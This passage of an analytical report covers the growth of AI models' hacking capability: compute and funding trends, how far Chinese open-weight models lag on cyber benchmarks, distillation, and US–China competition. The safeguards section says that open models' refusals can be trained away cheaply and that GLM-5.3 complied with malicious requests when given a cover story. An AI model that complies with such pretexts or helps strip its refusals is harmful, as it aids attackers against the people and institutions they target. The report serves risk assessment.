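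Better coding agents bring in revenue, which buys computing power, which helps to make better coding agents. If hacking skill rises with coding skill, companies that pay for coding agents are also funding models that are better at hacking.

Anthropic's revenue doesn't yet cover the computing power it has ordered. Tom's Hardware puts the company's computing contracts at roughly $800 billion in total and estimates that the five largest will cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered. Revenue in the third quarter was running at about $68 billion a year. Investors are covering the gap. In November 2026, the company's share sale and a private placement raised more than $107 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it already had $131 billion in hand. Together, these sums would cover the average annual bill for the five largest contracts for about two years,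 even with no revenue.

Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. The private placement raised $26 billion from companies that included Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). All five sell Anthropic chips or computing power. Amazon and Google are also among Anthropic's largest shareholders, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with each of them. A supplier's investment pays for real chips, but it is weaker evidence of demand for AI than a customer's payment, because the supplier gets some of the money back as sales.

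OpenAI's finances are less clear because it has not published a prospectus. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites a Reuters source who said in October that OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of $50 billion and should reach $70 billion by the end of the year. A few weeks earlier, Axios had put the annual rate at nearly $70 billion. Both figures come from unnamed people, and they conflict unless the sources measured revenue differently.

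Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter growth fell from 147% to 47% in the third quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for coding agents is nearly saturated, in which case the company could struggle to pay for the computing power it has ordered. Mowshowitz instead blames a run of weak models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. If he is right, the slowdown gives Anthropic more reason to spend on research, since customers evidently leave when a rival's model is better.

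### Hacking skill as a by-product of coding

AISI considers better hacking a by-product of broader gains, including in coding. This is plausible because hacking and programming overlap heavily. To fix a bug, a programmer reads unfamiliar code, works out which input makes it misbehave, writes a test and interprets the error. Someone looking for a vulnerability does the same things, but then tries to exploit the misbehaviour instead of removing it. AISI describes software engineering as a related but broader skill set than hacking.

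The similar doubling times for hacking and software fit this view. Perhaps stronger evidence comes from Irregular's short tests, in which GPT-6 Astra clearly beat its predecessor at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but hardly at all at evading detection. If hacking skill came mainly from coding, it would probably improve in this uneven way, because ordinary programming gives a model plenty of practice at finding faults and none at hiding from a security team. However, the tests were small, and a developer that trained a model directly on hacking exercises could produce the same pattern, since most exercises reward finding the flag and ignore how easily the model's activity could be detected.

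Coding-focused models also do well at hacking. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, was one of the two leaders in the Lyptus study. Claude Mythos Preview was further ahead of the trend in hacking than in general capability, so general progress doesn't explain all of its hacking skill. Unusually large gains in coding or direct training in security could explain the rest.

Developers have reasons to train models directly on security tasks. Hacking exercises suit trial-and-error training because a program can grade them. Customers also pay for models that find flaws in their own systems. Outsiders cannot easily find out how much of this training takes place. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its computing power between training, research and customers, let alone how much of the training involves security.

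A developer could measure how much hacking exercises add by training two copies of a model, one with the exercises and one without, and comparing them on tests like AISI's. If the copy without the exercises did nearly as well, leaving them out would do little to limit hacking skill, and developers would have to rely on safeguards and restricted access. If it did much worse, developers could slow the growth of offensive capability by leaving the exercises out, without giving up their coding business. Current evidence suggests that coding contributes a lot to hacking skill, but it isn't enough to estimate how much.

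### What a slowdown in computing would do

A simple calculation shows how much might depend on continued growth in computing power. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and it assumes that effective compute drives all growth in the time horizon. Suppose training computation grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold:

effective compute: 5 × 3 = 15 times a year, or log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 doublings

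time horizon: 12 / 5.7 ≈ 2.1 doublings a year (Lyptus, since 2024)

3.9 / 2.1 ≈ 1.86 doublings of effective compute per doubling of the horizon

Now suppose growth in training computation slows to 2.24-fold a year. Since 2.24 is the square root of 5, computation takes twice as long to double:

effective compute: 2.24 × 3 = 6.7 times a year, or about 2.75 doublings

time horizon: 2.75 / 1.86 ≈ 1.48 doublings a year, or one every 8.1 months

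The result depends only modestly on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues give an interval of twofold to 37-fold a year for that rate. Across that interval, the same slowdown lengthens the doubling time to between 6.7 and 8.8 months.

It depends much more on whether algorithms keep improving at the same pace when computing power is scarcer. Whitfill and colleagues assume that they would not. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and the rate of algorithmic progress depends on how much computing power researchers have for experiments. Write g for a yearly growth rate on a logarithmic scale and ε for the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The model then has two equations:

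g(horizon) = ε × [g(training compute) + g(algorithms)]

g(algorithms) = k × g(experimental compute)

Here k measures how strongly experiments drive algorithmic progress. If training and experiments each keep the same share of the total, both grow at the same rate, and the equations combine into:

g(horizon) = ε(1 + k) × g(total compute)

If computing power grew half as fast, the horizon would therefore also grow half as fast, and its doubling time would rise from 5.7 months to 11.4. When the model also includes human researchers, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the horizon's growth rate would fall by about 45% instead, for a doubling time of 10.4 months.

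The table applies both assumptions to several rates of growth in computing power.

| Growth in computing power per year | Doubling time if algorithms still improve threefold | Doubling time if algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (recent trend) | 5.7 months | 5.7 months |
| 3.6-fold (training runs stop getting longer) | 6.5 months | 7.2 months |
| 2.5-fold (growth matches chip production) | 7.7 months | 10.0 months |
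| 2.24-fold (computation takes twice as long to double) | 8.1 months | 11.4 months |

Even in the slowest case, the horizon a little more than doubles each year.

Whitfill and colleagues forecast progress on METR's software tasks using OpenAI's 2025 projections of its own spending, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. In their forecast, the slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If extra computation also brings diminishing returns, even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

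These dates depend on spending plans that can change quickly. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, for example, rose from about $55 billion to $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026. Applying the forecast to hacking also assumes that hacking skill will continue to follow coding skill.

### Does computing power cause the growth?

A bigger training run doesn't guarantee a model that is better at coding. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less computation in its final training run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but it was the better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

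But OpenAI shifted its efforts to post-training, the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text, when developers improve its reasoning and behaviour. Epoch AI thinks the total computation behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on computing for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The example is therefore stronger evidence against using the final training run to measure investment than against the importance of computing power.

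Any two things that grow exponentially will appear closely related on a chart, even if neither causes the other. OpenAI's research computing and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, but many other things may have too, such as the number of people using its products. Better models also attract the money that pays for more chips, so causation runs in both directions.

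Whitfill and colleagues tried to get around this by comparing models within two open families, Llama 3.1 from Meta and Qwen 2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models in each family differ mainly in size. They share the same training methods but used very different amounts of computation. Within each family, the horizon rose steadily with computation, and ten times as much computation gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. Because the algorithms stayed the same, this is better evidence of cause and effect than two trends rising together. The evidence is still limited, because the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, the gains tapered off somewhat for the largest models, and none of the tests measured hacking.

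Computing power also does not explain why growth sped up. Training computation has grown at roughly the same rate since 2020, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that chip sales have grown more slowly since 2024 than during a surge in 2023. Yet hacking horizons have grown faster since 2024. If doubling the horizon had always taken 1.86 doublings of effective compute, Lyptus's longer-run doubling time of 9.8 months would have required only 2.3 doublings of effective compute a year. A fivefold rise in computation each year provides that alone, leaving no room for algorithmic progress before 2024. Something else must have changed, and the obvious candidate is the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Investment paid for the research behind them, but nobody could have calculated the size of the gain from the amount spent.

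Developers do not always use the computing power they can afford. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, while it was struggling to meet demand for Claude.

### AI-assisted research

Models may also speed up the research that produces their successors. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its products and that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code a day as they did in 2021–2024. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this speedup the core of its business plan. In his summary, Anthropic intends to "close the loop" by having AI systems improve AI systems, and claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

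Progress would depend less on investment if AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms without many more chips. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming that computing power for experiments, not research labour, is the bottleneck. Their forecast of long delays would no longer apply if such progress were possible.

Producing eight times as much code makes research less than eight times as fast, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing code takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the same project needs 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 65% of the original time, a speedup of about 1.5 times. The gain is smaller if experiments have to wait for chips.

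Anthropic's spending suggests that chips still matter a great deal. Its computing bill for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year, and it says that customers want more computing power than it has. A company whose models could replace experiments with better ideas would need to buy less.

The capability measures do not show a further acceleration either. Epoch AI's general index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and that rate had hardly changed by November 2026. This is evidence against a large recent boost from AI-assisted research. It doesn't rule out some boost, because improvements may get harder to find as models advance, and help from AI may have kept the rate from falling. Mythos Preview's lead on the cyber index doesn't settle whether AI-assisted research has sped up progress, because one model can be ahead of a trend for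 many reasons.

### Limits on power, memory and finance

Investment takes time to become computing power. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

Two physical shortages could slow the growth further. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, which only a few companies make in large quantities. Data centres need a great deal of electricity, and a new power station or grid connection can take years to build. Epoch AI's figures on chip sales show total computing power still growing 2.5-fold a year in October 2026, which suggests that memory was not severely short, since a severe shortage would have reduced the number of finished chips. The figures are weaker evidence about electricity, because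 they count chips when companies buy them, whether or not there is power to run them. Politics may also slow construction. Khaleej Times links the Democrats' large gains in the November 2026 US midterm elections partly to public scepticism about data centres.

The financial limit is easier to see. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left in the third quarter of 2025 after running costs and investment. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Of the four big spenders, only Microsoft still brought in more cash than it spent. The others can borrow. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

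Investors have become less patient with this spending. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of its market value in a day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* explains that the older businesses that pay for the data centres are growing more slowly, partly because of AI. Google earns less from advertising when people use its AI search instead of ordinary search. Three weeks later, however, investors bought Anthropic's shares at a price above the range the company had first proposed, so money was still available to a company with fast-growing sales.

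Computing power could grow more slowly in 2027 even if spending keeps rising. LaC News24 cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion that year, about 1.6 times the 2026 total for the big four. If a dollar again buys 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before, the amount they buy would grow 2.2-fold, almost exactly the rate in the slowdown example. The leading developers could still grow faster by taking a larger share of the chips, but only until they hold most of them. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up chip production from there would require dramatic economic changes.

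A sudden loss of investor confidence would take time to affect models' skills. Anthropic links its recent revenue to computing capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, and it can't cancel most of its large contracts unless the supplier fails to deliver. The main exception is a deal for up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceXAI, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

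## How far Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier

In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. (Developers of closed models keep the parameters private.) Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, but the two categories differ. Meta's Llama models are open-weight and American, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 was closed from its launch on 16 July 2026 until its developer released the weights. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the open-weight lag would grow even if their models kept pace with American ones. Public tests also can't measure the capability of Chinese companies' unreleased models.

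### How to measure a lag

Evaluators measure how far an open-weight model trails by finding an earlier closed model with about the same score and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), came out in June 2026. It did about as well on AISI's 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so it trailed by four months.

The lag is shortest on the day of release. In mid-August, GLM-5.2 still matched only a February model, so it was six months behind.

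The same lag in months means a larger capability gap when the frontier is improving faster. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every D months, it is 2^(L/D) times as long as the horizon of a model that trails by L months. Lyptus estimated that GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, trailed the frontier by 5.7 months. It also estimated that the frontier's time horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The two figures measure different things and match by coincidence. Together they imply that the frontier's horizon was about twice as long as GLM-5's.

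A shorter lag therefore doesn't have to mean a smaller gap. The midpoints of AISI's two ranges are 8 months for 2025 and 5.5 months for 2026. The 2025 lag corresponds to a twofold gap in horizon with AISI's older doubling time of eight months, and the 2026 lag to a 2.3-fold gap with the newer one of 4.7 months. On these figures, open-weight models had not caught up, and the lag shrank only because the frontier was moving faster. But if the frontier was already doubling every 4.7 months in 2025, the gap narrowed from 3.3-fold to 2.3-fold.

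### Different lags on short tasks and ranges

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four of AISI's difficulty levels. The closest closed models were the same when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a government body that also tests frontier models, separately judged GLM-5.2's hacking skill to be similar to that of Opus 4.6.

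On The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, which put it five months behind. On the range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leading models at hacking. V4-Pro's lag on the range was therefore more than seven months, which is outside AISI's headline figure.

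Training is one likely reason for the difference, because long operations are harder to build and slower to practise than short exercises. AISI's range results can't confirm this, and AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, makes the Kimi models. In November 2025, its Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement in hacking on an earlier DeepSeek model, according to CAISI. Kimi K3 was a bigger step. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), first published on 23 July, gives these results:

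| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps of The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench flaws used to run arbitrary code (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

The US average on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's zero come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*.

Kimi K3's results on The Last Ones suggest a lag of about five months. It averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 managed in February with the same token limit. Kimi K3 also finished The Last Ones once in ten runs, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. That three-month gap understates the lag, since one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

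The gap was wider on exploits. The leading US models succeeded on nearly half of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. A model that succeeded on none would be unlikely to have a true success rate above about 7%, if the tasks were independent. CAISI's overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is uncertain, though, because it is based only on ExploitBench.

The evaluators turned off the US models' safeguards, so the comparison is not with those models as customers normally get them, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. An attacker without special access might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger closed model that refuses. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

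### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after GLM-5.2. CAISI's parent agency estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading US models by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry used Epoch AI's cyber index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and got a longer lag of six to seven months. That lag would put GLM-5.3 level with the frontier of January or February, where AISI and CAISI had already placed GLM-5.2. Different benchmarks probably explain much of this disagreement, since Epoch AI's index includes exploit tests and cyber ranges, on which earlier open-weight models did worse.

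Anthropic's own tests support the shorter estimate of the lag. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference of 1.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview dates from April, so GLM-5.3 trailed by four to five months on this test.

On Irregular's longer operations, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result for any open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 12 of 12, although the tests were not identical. GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none in February. If the scenarios were similarly difficult, GLM-5.3 was ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex, a leading closed model from six months earlier, but far behind the newest closed models.

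| Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Lyptus, time horizon | 5.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, The Last Ones (average steps) | About 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, exploits | 4–5 months |
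| GLM-5.3 | Barry, Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |

### Copying, real skill or practice for the test

Chinese developers may have shortened the lag by distillation, which means sending a stronger model many requests and training their own model to produce similar answers. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party claim that major Chinese developers did this through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. They conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. The committees were arguing for action against Chinese models, and outsiders can't check their whole case because some of the material is in a classified annex.

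Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder suggests distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did better on general tests than on hacking. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so someone copying its models would collect many good answers about programming but few about exploits.

GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern. CAISI found that it hacks about as well as a model from February 2026, but that its overall ability is similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. If blocked answers held back every developer that copies other models, GLM-5.2 should have been weaker at hacking than overall. Z.ai could still have copied ordinary coding answers, which would also help with hacking, or trained the model on its own security exercises.

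Z.ai appears to have trained GLM-5.3 specifically for cyber work, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports, although the company's announcement called the model's cyber capabilities "emergent". noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". If so, a developer can improve a model's hacking skill within two months without training a new base model. The post-training could still have involved copying, because it can use another model's answers as well as trial and error.

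An April 2026 White House memorandum claimed that distilled models match the originals only on selected benchmarks. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a blog post by security practitioners, reports a counterexample. GLM 5.1, allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, beat that model on a private test of finding and exploiting flaws the testers had already discovered, including one at a major American bank. Copying alone is unlikely to make a model better than its source, but the result comes from a single company's test.

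Some of the Chinese models' apparent skill is specific to particular tests. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that GLM-5.2 came close to Claude Mythos at detecting vulnerabilities, which would mean a lag of only about two months. Yet it did much worse than the leading US models at building exploits and moving across a network. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find vulnerabilities in open-source code, and code recalled from memory contributed to about 80% of the successes Irregular examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Realtid adds that the testers had planted these flaws. A model that remembers the original program can spot a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this does not help it find a flaw that was always there. Closed models may also do this, so we can't tell from the 80% figure how much recall shortens the measured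 lag.

GLM-5.2 trails the frontier by only four months on AISI's short tasks, and memorised solutions are a poor explanation for so small a lag because the tasks are private. The better open-weight models seem to have real hacking skill, though less on long operations than their scores on short tasks suggest. It is unknown how much of that skill comes from copying American models. The answer matters for forecasts because developers of closed models could lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking copiers, but could do little about skill that Chinese companies develop themselves.

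### Lower prices

AISI compared the models at their developers' advertised prices:

| | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range run of 100 million tokens | About $85 | $46 | About $85 | $1.19 |
| Short task that both models in the pair always solved | $15.17 | $6.12 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

An attacker could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run. The low price helps less on a network like The Last Ones, where V4-Pro usually doesn't get as far as Opus. The short-task prices also exclude every task that either model sometimes failed.

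Running a model may be expensive, even though downloading it is free. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Many attackers would therefore rent servers or pay a hosting company.

Attackers already use cheap open models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that someone used an open-source testing tool and a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro was not the strongest open-weight model in AISI's tests, so some attackers may care more about price and availability than about the highest score.

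### Removable safeguards and permanent releases

Developers of closed models run classifiers and account monitoring on their own servers, so these safeguards do not cover a copy running elsewhere. A downloaded model keeps only its refusal training, which is part of its parameters, and anyone who has the parameters can train the model further until it stops refusing. The House committees estimated that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick with cleverly worded prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but warned that users who host it themselves can still get around its safeguards.

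Attackers often don't need to retrain the model to get around its refusals. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. In Anthropic's tests, it refused openly malicious requests but complied 64% of the time when given a cover story.

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. The delay gave Z.ai time to fix problems before release. If it missed any, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't delete the copies people already have. By contrast, Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models for all users in June 2026, after a US export order.

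### When open-weight models might reach Astra's level

The NCSC's Peter Haigh put the open-weight lag at four to six months and concluded that "Astra-comparable cyber capabilities will likely become available in open models during 2027", Help Net Security reports. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026, so a constant lag gives much more precise dates:

| Lag | Open-weight model at GPT-6 Astra's level |
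|---|---|
| 4 months | January 2027 |
| 6 months | March 2027 |
| 7 months | April 2027 |
| 10 months | July 2027 |

Haigh's forecast is much more cautious than his figure for the lag implies. It would still be right if a comparable model appeared in December 2027, almost 16 months after Astra.

There are good reasons for that caution. AISI warned that GLM-5.2's results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 then roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits in Anthropic's test, but completed far fewer of Irregular's long operations than GPT-6 Astra. Astra's most distinctive result, solving the hardened Zero Energy network, also required a long operation, and open-weight models have trailed most on those. Developers could also choose not to publish their strongest models, and the House committees cite reports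 that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to them.

"Astra-comparable" could mean matching Astra's scores on short tasks or being able to solve Zero Energy. An open-weight model may well match the scores months before one can solve Zero Energy. If no open-weight model has solved Zero Energy by early April 2027, the lag on that test will be more than seven months, longer than the range AISI reported in July 2026.

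## Whether US–China competition keeps the pace up

Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months on most hacking tests, close enough for both countries to think of AI as a race. Many officials and executives go further and argue that the race itself keeps the growth going. Their argument has three premises:

1. Each government believes that leading in AI would give it a decisive advantage.
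2. Neither trusts the other to slow down if it slowed down first.
3. Governments therefore leave their companies free to build stronger models, and the companies keep investing despite the cyber risk.

### Who believes the premises

The American government openly describes AI development as a race. In *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, subtitled *Winning the Race*, the White House wrote that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Some AI executives agree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a January 2025 essay that export controls on chips could decide whether only the United States, or both it and China, would have the most powerful systems.

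The evidence about Beijing is weaker. In 2017, China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But that plan predates today's chatbots and agents, and a country can want to lead in AI without racing to build the most capable model.

American officials have shown distrust of China. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that President Trump does not want to share the US technological lead with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, has said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. But neither government has tried slowing down to see how the other would respond, so the second premise is mostly untested. It would also be hard to test, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a data centre is training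 a new model or serving customers.

According to Mowshowitz's summary of its prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. Its closest rivals are American, so this is evidence of a race, but not specifically of a race with China.

The argument also needs distrust to be the real obstacle, which a simple model can show. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability q that its rival would also slow down. Slowing down reduces harm by S. It costs L if the rival carries on. If the rival slows down too, it costs only G, the lead the government could have gained by carrying on alone. The government then carries on if:

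(1 − q)L + qG > S

With invented values of 10 for L, 4 for S and 2 for G, the government would slow down once it was more than 75% confident that its rival would do the same. A treaty with good inspections could provide that confidence. But if G were 5, the government would carry on even if it were certain its rival would slow down, because it would value pulling ahead more than the reduction in harm. American officials talk both about winning, which suggests a high G, and about not falling behind, which suggests a high L, so we can't tell from their words alone whether an agreement would be enough.

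### Public support and light regulation

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily show frontier models to the government before release. S&P Global (2026) reports that developers can give officials access up to 30 days early and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model first. Even if every company used the full 30 days, this would delay releases by up to a month, but it would not slow the growth in capability because the models would already be trained.

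Light regulation speeds up frontier AI development only relative to the stricter rules a government would otherwise have adopted. The European Union's rules are somewhat stricter. According to Riegler and colleagues, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand information about the largest general-purpose models, evaluate them and, if necessary, restrict their availability. The Commission can therefore limit access to a model in Europe, but it has no power over training in California or Beijing.

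Governments can affect training more directly by helping companies build data centres and power infrastructure. The 2025 plan promised faster permits for both, and electricity is one of the limits on computing power. This help probably speeds up frontier development a little. But most of the money is private, and the largest data-centre companies are spending it mainly because they expect customers to pay for the computing power.

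### Military and intelligence demand

Spies and armed forces want tools for breaking into computers, and frontier models are increasingly good ones. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, a group it linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent. The attackers didn't need a Chinese frontier model, and they didn't have to pay to train any model.

The US government's published spending on offensive cyber operations is small compared with what AI companies spend. The budget law of July 2025 set aside $1 billion for such operations in the Indo-Pacific over about four years. Anthropic spent roughly that much every month in early 2026 on computing for training, research and internal use. Intelligence budgets are secret, so the true total could be much higher, but it would have to be many times the published sum to affect the pace of training much.

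Military customers also have limited power over developers. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist, according to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Even so, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier. On the public evidence, government demand spreads the use of existing hacking skill more than it speeds up development of new skill.

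### Controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This is the only one of the four channels meant to slow a rival, and Chinese developers say it does slow them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

How much lag could a shortage of chips cause? Within families of similar models, Whitfill and colleagues found that ten times as much training computation gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Suppose Chinese developers trained with a tenth of the computation that American ones used, and were otherwise equally good. If the frontier doubled its horizon every 4.7 months, the Chinese lag would be:

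log₂ 2.8 × 4.7 months ≈ 1.49 × 4.7 ≈ 7 months

That is at the upper end of the lags that AISI and others have measured for open-weight models. The tenfold gap is hypothetical and the relationship comes from software tasks, so the match doesn't prove that chips explain the lag. But it shows that Chinese models could stay within a year of the frontier even with a severe chip shortage, especially if their developers also learn from American models' answers.

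Washington has not pressed this advantage as hard as it would if it cared only about winning. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, added no one to its export blacklist between October 2025 and July 2026, the longest gap since 2008 according to a think tank's count cited by S&P Global. BIS also has a policy of not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that extended export controls to model weights, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). But BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, which would help it police existing controls.

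The United States may be showing restraint partly because it wants other things from China. The September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping also covered tariffs and American worries about supplies of rare earths. A government that trades off its interests in AI against farm exports and minerals is still competing, but it doesn't put its lead in AI above everything else.

### Open release as a strategy

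A company that trails the frontier can publish its models' weights to win users who would otherwise pay the leader. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American companies such as Meta pioneered this practice and that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead it. This mainly spreads capability, because attackers can download a published model as easily as anyone else.

Open release may also speed up the frontier indirectly. If customers can get last spring's performance for much less money, the leaders have to offer something better. The *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement is some evidence of price pressure, since Anthropic charges 20% less per token for that model than for Fable 5.1. But OpenAI and Google also compete with Anthropic, and falling costs would allow a price cut without any pressure from China.

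American restrictions could make Chinese open models more attractive. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models to countries without their own frontier developer, as a hedge against losing access to closed models, but warn that open-weight models bring political risks of their own. In June 2026, the US government gave those countries a practical reason to consider open-weight models.

### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

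Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model that month. Fable 5 had safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Three days later, the Commerce Department put both under export controls. The dates below come from Anthropic's statements and the law firm Mayer Brown.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
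| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign person can use either model, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| 26 June | The department exempts listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

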